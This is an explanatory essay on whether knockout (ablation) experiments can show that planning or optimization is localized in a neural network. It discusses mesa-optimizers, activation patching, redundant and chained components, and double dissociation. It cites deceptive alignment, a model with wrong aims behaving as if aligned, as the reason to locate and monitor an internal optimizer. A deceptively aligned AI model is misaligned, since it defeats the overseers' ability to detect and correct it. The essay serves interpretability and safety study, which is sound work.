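# Can knockout experiments show that optimization is localized in a neural network?

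## What would it mean for a network to contain a locatable optimizer?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the function's outputs score well on some task. Engineers choose the task and the procedure, but they do not write the method the trained network uses, and often they do not know what it is. Some trained networks behave as though they plan. For example, a chess network gives up a knight and later checkmates with a rook, or a language model writes the second line of a couplet so that it ends in a rhyme. An engineer who suspects that such a network plans towards a goal may want to find the part that does the planning. One way to look for it is to remove a part and see whether the planning stops. Biologists have long used this kind of experiment on brains and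 genomes. Neuroscientists call the removal a lesion, geneticists call it a knockout, and machine-learning researchers call it an ablation. What the experiment can show depends on what "the part that does the planning" means, and the phrase can mean several different things.

Researchers look for a locatable optimizer largely for safety reasons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe a gap between what models can do and what is known about how they do it. They argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong aims behaves as if it had the right ones. If planning happened in one identifiable place, an engineer could monitor that place or switch it off, but there would be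 no single place to switch off if the whole network shared the work.

### What makes something an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, a rule for scoring candidates. The objective must be "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, qualifies because it searches through possible weights, and a program that plans routes also qualifies.

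A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. Its designer searched among possible tools for holding water. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but the classifier generally performs no optimization itself.

Training may produce a network that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (they take "mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and call the training process the base optimizer. Engineers specify the base optimizer's objective but not the mesa-optimizer's, which is whatever criterion happened to give good results during training.

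On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, specifically the algorithm it runs, and not on its inputs and outputs. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) compares a book that lists the best chess openings with a much shorter program that finds the same moves by searching through their consequences. The two could play identical openings, but only the program would be an optimizer. An observer could try positions that the book might lack, but finding no gaps might only mean that the book is long. Because behaviour can suggest optimization but cannot prove it, researchers examine the network's internals.

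Hubinger and colleagues also warn that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, when that network implements an optimization process, and not to a subsystem or subagent inside it. The definition therefore leaves open whether the search happens in any particular place. A network could meet it with a compact routine in three layers or with a computation spread across every layer. Failing to find an optimizing module therefore does not show that the network is not an optimizer.

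### Goal-directed behaviour, look-ahead, search and objectives

Several things usually occur together in a person who plans, so it is easy to see evidence of one and assume the others.

Goal-directed behaviour, the weakest of these, means only that the outputs reliably bring about some result. The bottle cap meets this standard. In a network, such behaviour can come from heuristics, which are learned rules that map features of the current situation to an action without working through the consequences. For example, a chess network might play a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, purely because of the geometric arrangement of the pieces.

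Look-ahead requires the network to use representations of future moves or states to choose its present action. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes a move from a single position, with the engine's external search program switched off. They found that in difficult puzzles this network represents its own next move after the opponent's reply, and that its present choice depends on that representation. However, they followed a single line of play and state that they did not test whether the network compares several lines. Such comparison is necessary for search, which here means generating more than one candidate plan, evaluating the candidates and choosing among them.

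Even clear evidence of search would leave the objective unknown. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network trained to reach doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would act alike in every training maze, and would act differently only when the doors are blue and something else is red. It is also unclear what an explicitly represented objective would look like. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and claim outright that it is a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function. Training penalized the network slightly for every step, but its internal values do not track route length at all. It tends to take short routes because they link box and target sooner. The 2019 definition does not settle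 whether a preference that lies in the timing of a process counts as "explicitly represented".

A network can also perform look-ahead that doesn't show in its moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though the correct move appears in its intermediate layers. Look-ahead operates normally in these positions, but later layers override its result by shifting the output towards safer play.

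### Parts of a network, and how to knock one out

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in numbers from the layer before it and passes on new ones. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Language models, and the version of Leela that Jenner's group studied, are transformers. A transformer treats its input as a row of positions, one for each word or piece of a word, or in Leela's case one for each of the 64 squares of the board. Every position has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe each layer as two blocks that read from this stream and add their results back to it:

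new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention block consists of several attention heads, each of which copies information from some positions to others. The feed-forward block transforms each position separately, and its smallest units are neurons. Leela has 15 layers with 24 heads each, or 360 heads in all. Each head contributes one term to a sum, so the immediate effect of removing a head is clear. Its term no longer carries what it normally would, and everything downstream works from the altered sum.

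Convolutional networks, often used for images and board-like games, arrange their activations in grids called channels, each with one number per location. In the Sokoban network, which has three layers of 32 channels, a channel may have high values on the squares from which a box will later move right.

A knockout in any of these networks leaves the weights alone. The researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the activation of the chosen component and lets the rest of the computation continue. There are three common choices for the new value:

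- Zero.
- The component's average over many inputs, which removes whatever is specific to this input but keeps the typical level. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.
- The component's value on another input, either a random one or one that the researcher picks to differ in a single respect. This is activation patching.

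Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate patching with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces one component's activation with the saved value. If the output moves towards "Paris", the component carried information about the landmark. If the saved activations came from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead, the same procedure would pick out components that carry information about the language of the text, and might not affect the model's recall of the fact.

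The result of a knockout depends on the replacement value, which can delete information and also send later layers a misleading signal. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They tested the small language model GPT-2 on a sentence-completion task. For the median component, substituting the least harmful constant did 11.1% as much damage as substituting zero and 33.0% as much as substituting the component's average value.

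Whether an optimizer can be located also depends on the size of the part being tested. Researchers can overwrite a whole layer at one position, a single head, a neuron, or only the connection between two components. A planner made up of pieces of many heads would not show up as a single head.

### Three claims that a knockout might support

Suppose that a researcher knocks out a component and the network plans badly afterwards. There are at least three things to conclude from this, in rising order of strength:

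1. Involvement: this part matters to planning. When its normal activity is missing, planning gets worse.
2. Execution: this part carries out planning. The generating, evaluating or choosing of plans takes place in it, and not merely in something that depends on it.
3. Exclusivity: planning happens only here. No other part of the network does the same work.

A network contains a locatable optimizer if all three claims hold for some reasonably small set of its components: involvement, execution and exclusivity. A knockout that damages planning is direct evidence only of involvement. Showing execution requires evidence about what the components compute, and showing exclusivity requires evidence about what the remaining components can do, which is studied by looking for necessary and sufficient sets of components.

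A recent search for a planning site in language models illustrates the difference between finding information at a site and showing that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and asked where the coming rhyme is held before the second line begins. In the largest model of each of three families, a simple classifier could read rhyme information from the activations at the line break. But a network can contain information it doesn't use. When Ma and Rui patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, switched rhymes substantially. The others continued to rely on the rhyme word itself.

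In Gemma, patching any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect. Patching five heads together produced the other rhyme in 46% of completions, compared with 63% when the researchers replaced the entire state at that position in the best layer. The five heads are therefore jointly involved, but it is much less clear whether they execute the optimization. They were chosen because they attend from the line break back to the rhyme word, and they may only bring the sound of the rhyme forward, while later layers select a word and steer the line towards it. The experiment was not designed to test exclusivity.

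### Is there reason to expect a module?

How useful knockouts can be depends partly on whether training tends to produce modules at all. NicholasKees and janus argue that it might, at least for general-purpose search. A search process that can pursue many different targets has to take its target as an input, which separates the machinery that searches from the machinery that supplies the target. Even a network trained towards a single target might benefit from this separation if it splits problems into subproblems, since each subproblem has its own target.

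They also argue that training should favour modules. Programmers divide code into functions that affect one another only through a few inputs and outputs, so that a change to one does not break the rest. Gradient descent alters a network in many small steps, and when more parts depend on one another, more of the possible steps will damage something. A modular optimizer is attractive for safety because whoever found the module might be able to read its target, or even substitute another.

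NicholasKees and janus are far from sure that transformers contain search. Information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, which puts a hard limit on the number of serial steps behind each prediction. A layer also cannot call itself, so if a search algorithm needs its evaluation function at five points in the computation, training has to build that function five times. They concede that there may be only a "giant bag of heuristics".

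Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) argue in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that although researchers talk about "searching for the optimizer module", transformers and convolutional networks probably won't contain one. They compare these networks to a grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who has no time for a tree search (exploring moves and replies step by step) and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower analysis. They expect networks to work in roughly this way, as a stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities mixed in.

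Their main reason is that a network of *n* layers would probably do better using them for good heuristics than for *n* steps of tree search. Networks can also pack many computations into the same activations, which researchers call superposition, and this favors compressed shortcuts over a clean routine copied from layer to layer. Hobbhahn and Peigné also point to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which reached a rating of 3055 without its tree search, a rating they say is above the best human players. They grant that this doesn't show whether the network simulates moves internally or only approximates the results of doing so.

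They think current models already do some optimization, in a messy and distributed way, and that stronger models will gradually do more. They also predict what kind of heuristics small networks will use. If they are right, a researcher should expect to find a great many components involved in optimization, but none used exclusively for it.

The economy argument has a weakness, which a reader pointed out in the comments on *Clarifying mesa-optimization*. If superposition gives a network so much room, the network can fit a copy of the search routine in every layer, especially when the routine helps with many tasks. The reply, given with great uncertainty, was that copies still seemed a poor use of space. Another reader took a middle position and expected many parts of a network to share circuits for general problem-solving that contain nothing like a textbook tree search. Such circuits could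 be localized even if they were made of heuristics.

Both essays reason from what an architecture makes easy, so the answer may differ between architectures. Hobbhahn and Peigné say that more recurrence would reopen all of their arguments. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, so it can learn a search step once and use it many times. (Language models that write out their reasoning gain something similar, since each word becomes input for the next, but part of the plan is then readable in the text.) The Sokoban network is recurrent and passes through its three layers three times before every move, while Leela's transformer is not recurrent. A compact planner in the Sokoban network would therefore be only weak evidence against Hobbhahn and Peigné, but one in Leela, or inside a single pass of a language model, would be hard for them to explain.

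## What can single and combined knockouts establish as a matter of logic?

A planning failure after a knockout does not show whether the removed part was the only place where planning happened. Checking this requires comparing several knockouts, which is easier with notation for the parts that still work. Let N be the set of suspected components, and let S be any subset of N. Then v(S) is the network's performance when every component of N outside S is removed. Parts that are not in N, such as those that read the input and produce the output, always keep working. Thus v(N) is the intact network's score, and v(∅) is the score with every suspected component removed.

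Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, use this notation for a computer model of yeast, in which the components are genes and the performance is, for example, growth. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies it to the units of trained neural networks. The notation gives an exact meaning to two terms:

- S is a sufficient set if v(S) is about as high as v(N).
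- S is a necessary set if v(N without S) is about as low as v(∅).

A function is localized if some small set of components S is both sufficient and necessary for it. In practice, a researcher has to decide beforehand how closely S must meet these two conditions.

The examples below assume clean knockouts, which delete information without any of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

### Two components, four wirings

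Suppose that an intact network scores 100 on a set of puzzles. Without planning it would score 40, because its heuristics solve some of the puzzles anyway. The researcher suspects two components, A and B, which might be wired in any of four ways:

- A alone plans, and B has nothing to do with it.
- A and B are copies, and either can do all the planning.
- A and B form a chain. A does the first half of the work and B finishes it, so planning needs both.
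- A and B each add 30 points, independently of each other.

| Wiring | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone plans | 40 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| A and B are copies | 100 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| A and B form a chain | 40 | 40 | 40 | +60 |
| Each adds 30 | 70 | 70 | 40 | 0 |

If A and B are copies, neither single knockout has any effect, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that neither component plans. If they form a chain, each knockout abolishes planning, and the researcher might report two separate planning sites. The two losses add up to 120 points, twice the 60 that planning contributes, because both knockouts break the same planning process, which passes through both components.

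The last column measures how far the two knockouts depend on each other:

interaction = v(N) − v(N without A) − v(N without B) + v(N without both)

For the copies, the interaction is 100 − 100 − 100 + 40 = −60. A negative interaction means that removing both components does more damage than the sum of the separate losses. For the chain, it is 100 − 40 − 40 + 40 = +60. The joint damage is smaller than the sum because once one link is broken, breaking the other does no further damage. An interaction of zero is consistent with both a lone planner and two independent contributors, so the researcher also needs the single-knockout scores to distinguish them.

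It is easy to confuse joint damage that is smaller than the sum of the separate damages with joint damage that is larger, partly because "redundancy" can describe both. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes joint knockouts in Geneformer, a network for single-cell biology. Removing two features from the same biological pathway had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 0.59 times. The paper calls this redundancy, and the features' effects do overlap. But a chain also produces joint damage smaller than the sum. If removing either part of a chain, or both, does 60 points of damage, the ratio is 60/120, or 0.5. Removing either of two copies alone does no damage, while removing both does 60 points. The Geneformer result is therefore not evidence that one feature can stand in for another.

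Averaging over puzzles can also hide an interaction. Suppose A and B are copies on half of the puzzles and a chain on the other half. The average score is then 70 without A, 70 without B and 40 without both, the same as if each component added 30 points. To notice the difference, a researcher would have to compute the scores for each puzzle, or at least for each type of puzzle.

Summarizing the results as one number per component does not help either. Deutscher and colleagues use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what a component adds over every order in which the components could be switched on. In the example, A gets 60 points and B gets none when A plans alone, but each gets 30 in the other three wirings. The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it does not distinguish copies from a chain because both produce the same scores.

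### Overdetermination

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects the problem of copies to overdetermination, an old problem in the philosophy of causation. On the counterfactual theory, C causes E if E would not have happened without C, which is also the reasoning behind a knockout. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, so the theory seems to imply that neither rock broke it.

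Mueller suggests that two neurons in a network might each be enough to push a third close to its maximum. When both are active, the second adds very little, so removing either one has almost no effect. A researcher testing neurons one at a time would leave both out of the explanation. The two neurons could also have different jobs. If one responds to geography and the other to politics, they could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions about countries, though more varied questions might distinguish them.

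Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit the bottle only if hers had missed. A network shows preemption when a backup part becomes active after the main part fails. Preempted causes are somewhat easier to find, because a researcher who has identified and removed the main part can then measure the backup's contribution. In overdetermination the causes act simultaneously, so there is no main part to find first, and the researcher may have to search over sets of components.

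It is less certain how often this happens in practice. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so each remains detectable. There are clearer cases in smaller networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a pair of units in a network that recognizes digits. The network classified many examples of one digit correctly after either unit was removed alone, but it misclassified more than half of those examples when both were removed.

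In the yeast model, single knockouts implicated 131 of the 619 genes in growth, and multiple knockouts implicated 215. The extra genes mattered little, since the first 131 accounted for up to 96% of the total contribution. But when Deutscher and colleagues scored the model on narrower tasks, such as producing one particular amino acid, single knockouts did much worse. For some of these tasks they revealed only 20% of the contributing genes, which accounted for only 40% of the contribution. This is probably because growth requires all of these products, so many genes are indispensable to it and single knockouts reveal them. Scoring a game-playing network on overall strength could mislead a researcher in the same way, because the indispensable parts might dominate the result while the copies within planning stay hidden.

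### Removing parts and putting them back

A researcher can remove one component from a working network, or remove every component and restore just one. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these two methods on a small circuit in which A and B both feed into C. If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), removing either A or B breaks the circuit, but restoring only one of them doesn't bring the output back because the other is still missing. If C needs only one input (an OR gate), removing either A or B has no effect, but restoring either one brings the output back.

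In the notation above, removal measures v(N without A), and restoration, strictly done, measures v({A}). With only two candidate components, these are the same experiments, since restoring A alone amounts to removing B. The difference matters when there are more. If ten components are copies of one another, removing any one leaves the score at 100, and restoring any one raises it from 40 to 100.

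Restoring one component alone fails when components have to work together. However, in ordinary activation patching, the parts downstream of A still respond to it. If A and B are successive links in a chain and B depends only on A, restoring A also restores B, and planning returns. If A and B are instead parallel inputs to an AND gate, restoring A would not bring planning back, although the knockout scores are the same as for a chain. To measure v({A}) exactly, the researcher has to hold B at its replacement value.

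In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this contrast to sort the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for some behaviour. AND and OR gates work as above, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. In terms of knockout scores, AND gates match the chain, OR gates match the copies, and ADDER gates match the independent contributors. Chen and colleagues prove that removal recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while restoration recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. A connection that only removal finds therefore belongs to an AND gate, one that only restoration finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

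They tried this on GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences. In a typical one, Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a drink, and the model should supply the name "Mary". After sorting the connections by gate type, they randomly removed one or two of those entering the same component, and did this 30 times for each component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a connection is classified as OR only if the removal search has already left it out.

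The components that the gates connect are more informative. The inputs to OR gates almost always came from components with the same function, as expected of copies, while AND gates tended to join components with different functions. This is some evidence that interchangeable parts exist in a language model, a question Mueller had left open. The counts of each gate type are less reliable, because one search method found AND, OR and ADDER connections in nearly equal numbers and another found far more ADDERs. Sorting connections into gate types also becomes unreliable if the removal and restoration searches keep very different numbers of connections.

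Copies cause a problem for researchers who look for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. Such a circuit needs only one input to each OR gate, so the search discards the rest, and which input it keeps can depend on the search order or starting values. Chen and colleagues found that the circuits varied more across random seeds when the search method used removal alone than when it also used restoration. So a researcher may find a compact planner that works well by itself in a network that contains several others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes a common version of this mistake, in which a researcher patches a set of components, sees the behaviour change, and calls the set "the" mechanism, even though other pathways may be equally sufficient.

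### How many knockouts would be enough?

Removing components two at a time, as geneticists do with double gene deletions, can detect a pair of copies that single knockouts miss, but it cannot detect three copies. Suppose that a researcher has removed every possible set of up to k components and the score has stayed at 100 each time. It could be that none of the components plans, or that k + 1 of them are copies of a planner, since at least one copy would then survive each knockout, and one copy is enough for a score of 100. The two networks give identical results in every experiment performed, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

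Models of real biological systems contain large backup sets of this general kind. Imielinski and Belta (2008), in *Exploiting the pathway structure of metabolism to reveal high-order epistasis*, searched a computer model of *E. coli* for minimal knockouts, which are sets of reactions that stop growth when all of them are removed but not when only some are. They found over 11,000. A large majority contained five or more reactions, so testing every combination of up to four would have missed them.

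Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. For Leela's 360 attention heads there are:

- 360 single knockouts
- 64,620 pairs
- 7,711,320 triples
- 688,235,310 sets of four

Every one of these needs a run over many chess positions. The number of all possible sets of heads, 2³⁶⁰, has 109 digits.

A general method that avoids this difficulty is also unlikely to exist. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) proves that, even with a complete description of a circuit of simple neurons, it is PSPACE-hard to find the smallest set of neurons that is enough for a behaviour, or to find the neurons that the behaviour cannot do without. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much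 easier to analyse.

A researcher can run fewer experiments by removing large groups of heads at once. Leela has 15 layers with 24 heads each. Removing all the heads in one layer at a time takes 15 experiments, and doing the same for every pair of layers takes another 105. These 120 experiments would expose any number of copies, provided that the copies all lie within two layers. If removing a whole layer's heads leaves the score at 100, and if removing parts never raises the score, then no smaller removal within that layer could have lowered it, so one experiment replaces more than 16 million. If the score falls, the researcher can split the group in half and try again.

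How much such a search guarantees depends on how many tests the researcher runs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that repeated halving finds a working circuit in a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the number of components, so 360 heads need roughly nine tests. But this guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one component whose removal would break it. Trying the components one by one takes 360 tests. Rechecking the remaining components until no single one can be removed may take on the order of 360², or about 130,000.

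If the researcher already has a set of candidate components, it is especially useful to run one experiment that keeps only the candidates and another that removes only the candidates. In the two-component example, with A as the candidate, these experiments distinguish all four wirings. The scores are 100 and 40 if A alone plans, 100 and 100 if A has a copy, 40 and 40 if A is part of a chain, and 70 and 70 if A is one of two independent contributors. Two experiments are enough however many components there are, but the researcher needs a good candidate set first. Keeping only a few heads out of 360 also puts the network in a state very unlike any that occurred in training, so a low score might mean only that the replacement values disrupted the remaining heads.

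*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85% of a model's behaviour on an animacy task, deletes it, and repeats the search on what remains. The second search found no strong, compact backup. This is better evidence of exclusivity than a single knockout would be, but the paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a much larger and more diffuse backup, or one that works on different inputs.

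### If removing parts never helps

Knockouts can establish much more if we assume that removing a component never raises the score. Under that assumption, if one set of components is necessary, no separate set can be sufficient. Suppose removing a set M lowers the score to 40, and some set S, which shares no components with M, could plan by itself and score 100. Removing M leaves all of S in place, and the other remaining components cannot lower the score, so the score after removing M should have been 100. It was 40, so no such S exists.

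This partly avoids the k + 1 argument, which applies when knockouts have no effect. If removing even one small set abolishes planning, the assumption rules out every complete spare planner elsewhere, so researchers don't need to test the millions of other combinations. But the removed set may be only one link in a long chain, with most of the planning done outside it.

Hadad and colleagues call the assumption monotonicity and derive a more general result from it. Every sufficient circuit must share at least one component with every necessary set, which they call a "blocking-set". The smallest set that overlaps with all the blocking-sets is then a smallest sufficient circuit. So knockouts can also provide evidence against localization. If 50 different components each abolish planning when removed singly, every sufficient set must contain all 50. Even an incomplete list of blocking-sets gives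 a minimum size for a sufficient circuit. Hadad and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers, looking only for blocking-sets of up to three components. No working circuit was smaller than the minimum they calculated, and some matched it.

### When removing parts does help

A backup planner can break the assumption if it stays inactive as long as the main planner appears to be working. Ordinary copies do not break it, since removing one never raises the score. Suppose the main planner has two pieces, one that computes the plan and one that keeps the backup off. With only the first piece removed, the backup stays off and the network has no plan, so the score drops to 40. Removing the second piece as well activates the backup, and the score returns to 100. The first piece is a necessary set by the definition above, even though the network has a complete second planner elsewhere.

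Language models do have parts that take over after damage, although the switch need not work in this way. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found later attention layers that contribute more when an earlier one is missing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) removed a whole class of heads thought to be central to GPT-2 small's choice of a name, but the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5% because other heads replaced them.

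Parts that interfere with one another are the other exception. Hadad and colleagues give an example using XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first of three components carries the right answer, and the other two carry an identical irrelevant signal. With all three present, the two irrelevant signals cancel and the output is correct. Removing either one leaves the other uncancelled, which makes the output wrong, but removing both makes it correct again. Single knockouts would identify all three components as necessary, although the first can produce the correct output alone.

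In the scores used above, removing either of the two irrelevant components would give 40 and removing both would give 100, so their interaction would be 100 − 40 − 40 + 100 = +120. If removing parts never helped, and the score could only lie between 40 and 100, no interaction could exceed 60 in either direction. A larger value therefore suggests that removing parts sometimes helps.

Removing a part sometimes improves a real network. In the digit-recognizing network, removing one pair of units together improved accuracy on one digit more than removing either unit alone, although the joint improvement was no larger than the sum of the two separate improvements. Leela may offer a case closer to planning. On the puzzles where its later layers override a correct move in favour of safer play, removing the components responsible might well raise the score.

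Hadad and colleagues show that a stricter standard for a working circuit guarantees the assumption. The circuit must give the right output over a continuous range of inputs, whatever values the removed components take over a range at least as wide. There is also a technical condition on how those values combine. Because such a circuit works regardless of what the removed components do, it cannot break when some of them return to normal. In small image classifiers, proofs that covered only variation in the removed components took between about three and ninety minutes on average, compared with a fraction of a second for ordinary methods. Many circuits found by the ordinary methods failed the stricter test.

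For a network of Leela's size, a researcher can only check the assumption by sampling, for example by removing components one after another in many random orders and checking whether the score ever recovers. If it never does, that is some reason to trust a necessary set, though the score might still recover under an untested combination.

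## If removing a part stops a behaviour, does that part perform it?

A knockout can stop a behaviour that the removed part never performed. It can also miss a part that plans, if the network has copies or backups of that part. In 1961, the psychologist Richard Gregory gave the example that removing a resistor from a radio can make it howl, which doesn't mean the resistor's job was to suppress howling. The resistor might have set an amplifier's operating voltage. Without it, the amplifier may repeatedly amplify its own output, making the loudspeaker howl.

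Gregory retold the story in an interview for the video archive Web of Stories. He said that a radio with a part missing is a different system, and all its remaining parts work under different conditions. Yet when brain damage produces a new symptom, he said, many neurologists conclude that the missing region had been holding the symptom back. Gregory accepted that vision, memory and planning have rough locations in the brain, but he objected to working out what each part of the brain does by removing it.

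The same mistake is possible when removing a part stops a behaviour. Unplugging a chess computer stops it from planning, although the plug plays no part in choosing moves. Similarly, if one attention head in a chess network supplied the positions of the opponent's pieces, removing it would ruin any planning that used them, even if the head did no planning itself.

### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

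Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers already understand. The machine was the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, tiny electrical switches, are connected. A simulation based on this wiring diagram could run the original games.

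Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of the chip. They fixed one transistor at a time in the "on" state and started each game. If the chip never drew the first frame, they counted that game as lost.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

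Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". A transistor does a small part of some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and the games are programs that use these operations in different orders. One game may need a particular operation before its first frame while the other two don't. With other games, or a longer run, the same transistor might matter for every game.

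The 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped all three games are no easier to interpret. Some could belong to the circuit that fetches instructions and others to the circuit that does arithmetic, but the experiment gives the same result for all of them.

There are two reasons not to apply these numbers directly to neural networks. First, a transistor stuck in the "on" state still sends a signal, often a wrong one, so some of the damage may be what Li and Janson call spoofing. Second, a processor is a general-purpose machine, so there was little reason to expect a part for each game. Training a network on chess alone might produce more specialized parts. Jonas and Kording themselves advise scepticism about generalizing from processors to brains.

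The main difficulty would remain even with perfectly clean knockouts, because starting a game involves many operations and each transistor contributes to only a few. Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum, at every step. Neural network researchers can choose the inputs freely, which helps. But solving a chess puzzle may also involve many operations, and a head that matters for the puzzle need not do anything like planning.

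Recording a part's activity doesn't show whether it performs the behaviour either. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose switching rate closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. None of the five they display has a direct role in setting the brightness. A component in a network could therefore be necessary for planning, and have activity that tracks the plan, without doing any of the planning.

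### Double dissociation

Testing a second task improves the experiment. Suppose a chess network without component X fails at puzzles that require look-ahead but still plays sensible moves in ordinary positions. X can't be a part the network needs in order to work at all, because the network still processes the board and produces moves. But the puzzles may be harder than ordinary positions, in which case almost any damage would affect them first.

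Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, deal with this by looking for a second lesion with the opposite effect. In a double dissociation, damage to X impairs task 1 but not task 2, while damage to Y does the reverse. This rules out the explanation that one task is just harder than the other. If the puzzles were merely more fragile, a lesion that ruined ordinary play should have ruined them too. Mancini and Magnuson note that researchers long considered double dissociations a gold standard for showing that the mind has separate modules.

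Double dissociation seems to be a poor test for modules in the microprocessor. Jonas and Kording mention possible Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. If damaging one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and damaging another stops only Space Invaders, the two games doubly dissociate, even though the chip has no module for either.

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, pointed out that researchers making such inferences generally assume that damage has only local effects, so the undamaged parts go on working as before. If this "locality" assumption holds, whatever the patient has lost is what the damaged part contributed. Otherwise, the loss may come partly from changes elsewhere, as in Gregory's radio.

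Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) replied in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asking in what way Farah's own computational models broke the assumption. The question also matters for artificial networks. A knockout doesn't change the remaining weights, so locality holds for the rules that the remaining components follow, but it can fail for their activity. Researchers can measure this failure by comparing the remaining activations before and after the knockout, which is much harder in a brain-damaged patient.

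Functions could be localized even if the locality assumption is false. For example, a network could contain a compact planner whose removal changes the activity of everything around it. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), another reply to *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, makes the general point and also argues that many neuropsychologists had already stopped relying on the assumption.

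### A double dissociation without two modules

The best-known counterexample is an artificial network that reads words aloud by way of their meanings, which Plaut (1995) examined in *Double dissociation without modularity*. The network grew out of earlier work on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and they read concrete words better than abstract ones (Plaut and Shallice, 1993, *Deep Dyslexia*). At least one patient reads abstract words better. By the usual reasoning, the brain should therefore have separate parts for the two kinds of word.

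The network had no such parts. It had one group of units for spelling, one for meaning and one for pronunciation, and every word passed through all of them. Two sets of connections are important here:

- The connections from the spelling units lead, through some intermediate units, to a first version of the word's meaning.
- The clean-up connections run between the meaning units and a further group of units. They pull a rough or incomplete meaning towards the meaning of a word that the network knows.

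Concrete and abstract words differed only in how the network represented them. In *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, an earlier version of the work, abstract words have fewer semantic features (the units of meaning that a word switches on).

When Plaut damaged the connections from spelling, the network mostly lost the ability to read abstract words, but when he damaged the clean-up connections, it mostly lost concrete words. This is probably because concrete words have many features, so the clean-up units can often recover their meaning even from a poor first version. Abstract words have fewer features, so clean-up helps less with them. The network therefore relies more on clean-up to read concrete words, and reads them worse when clean-up is damaged.

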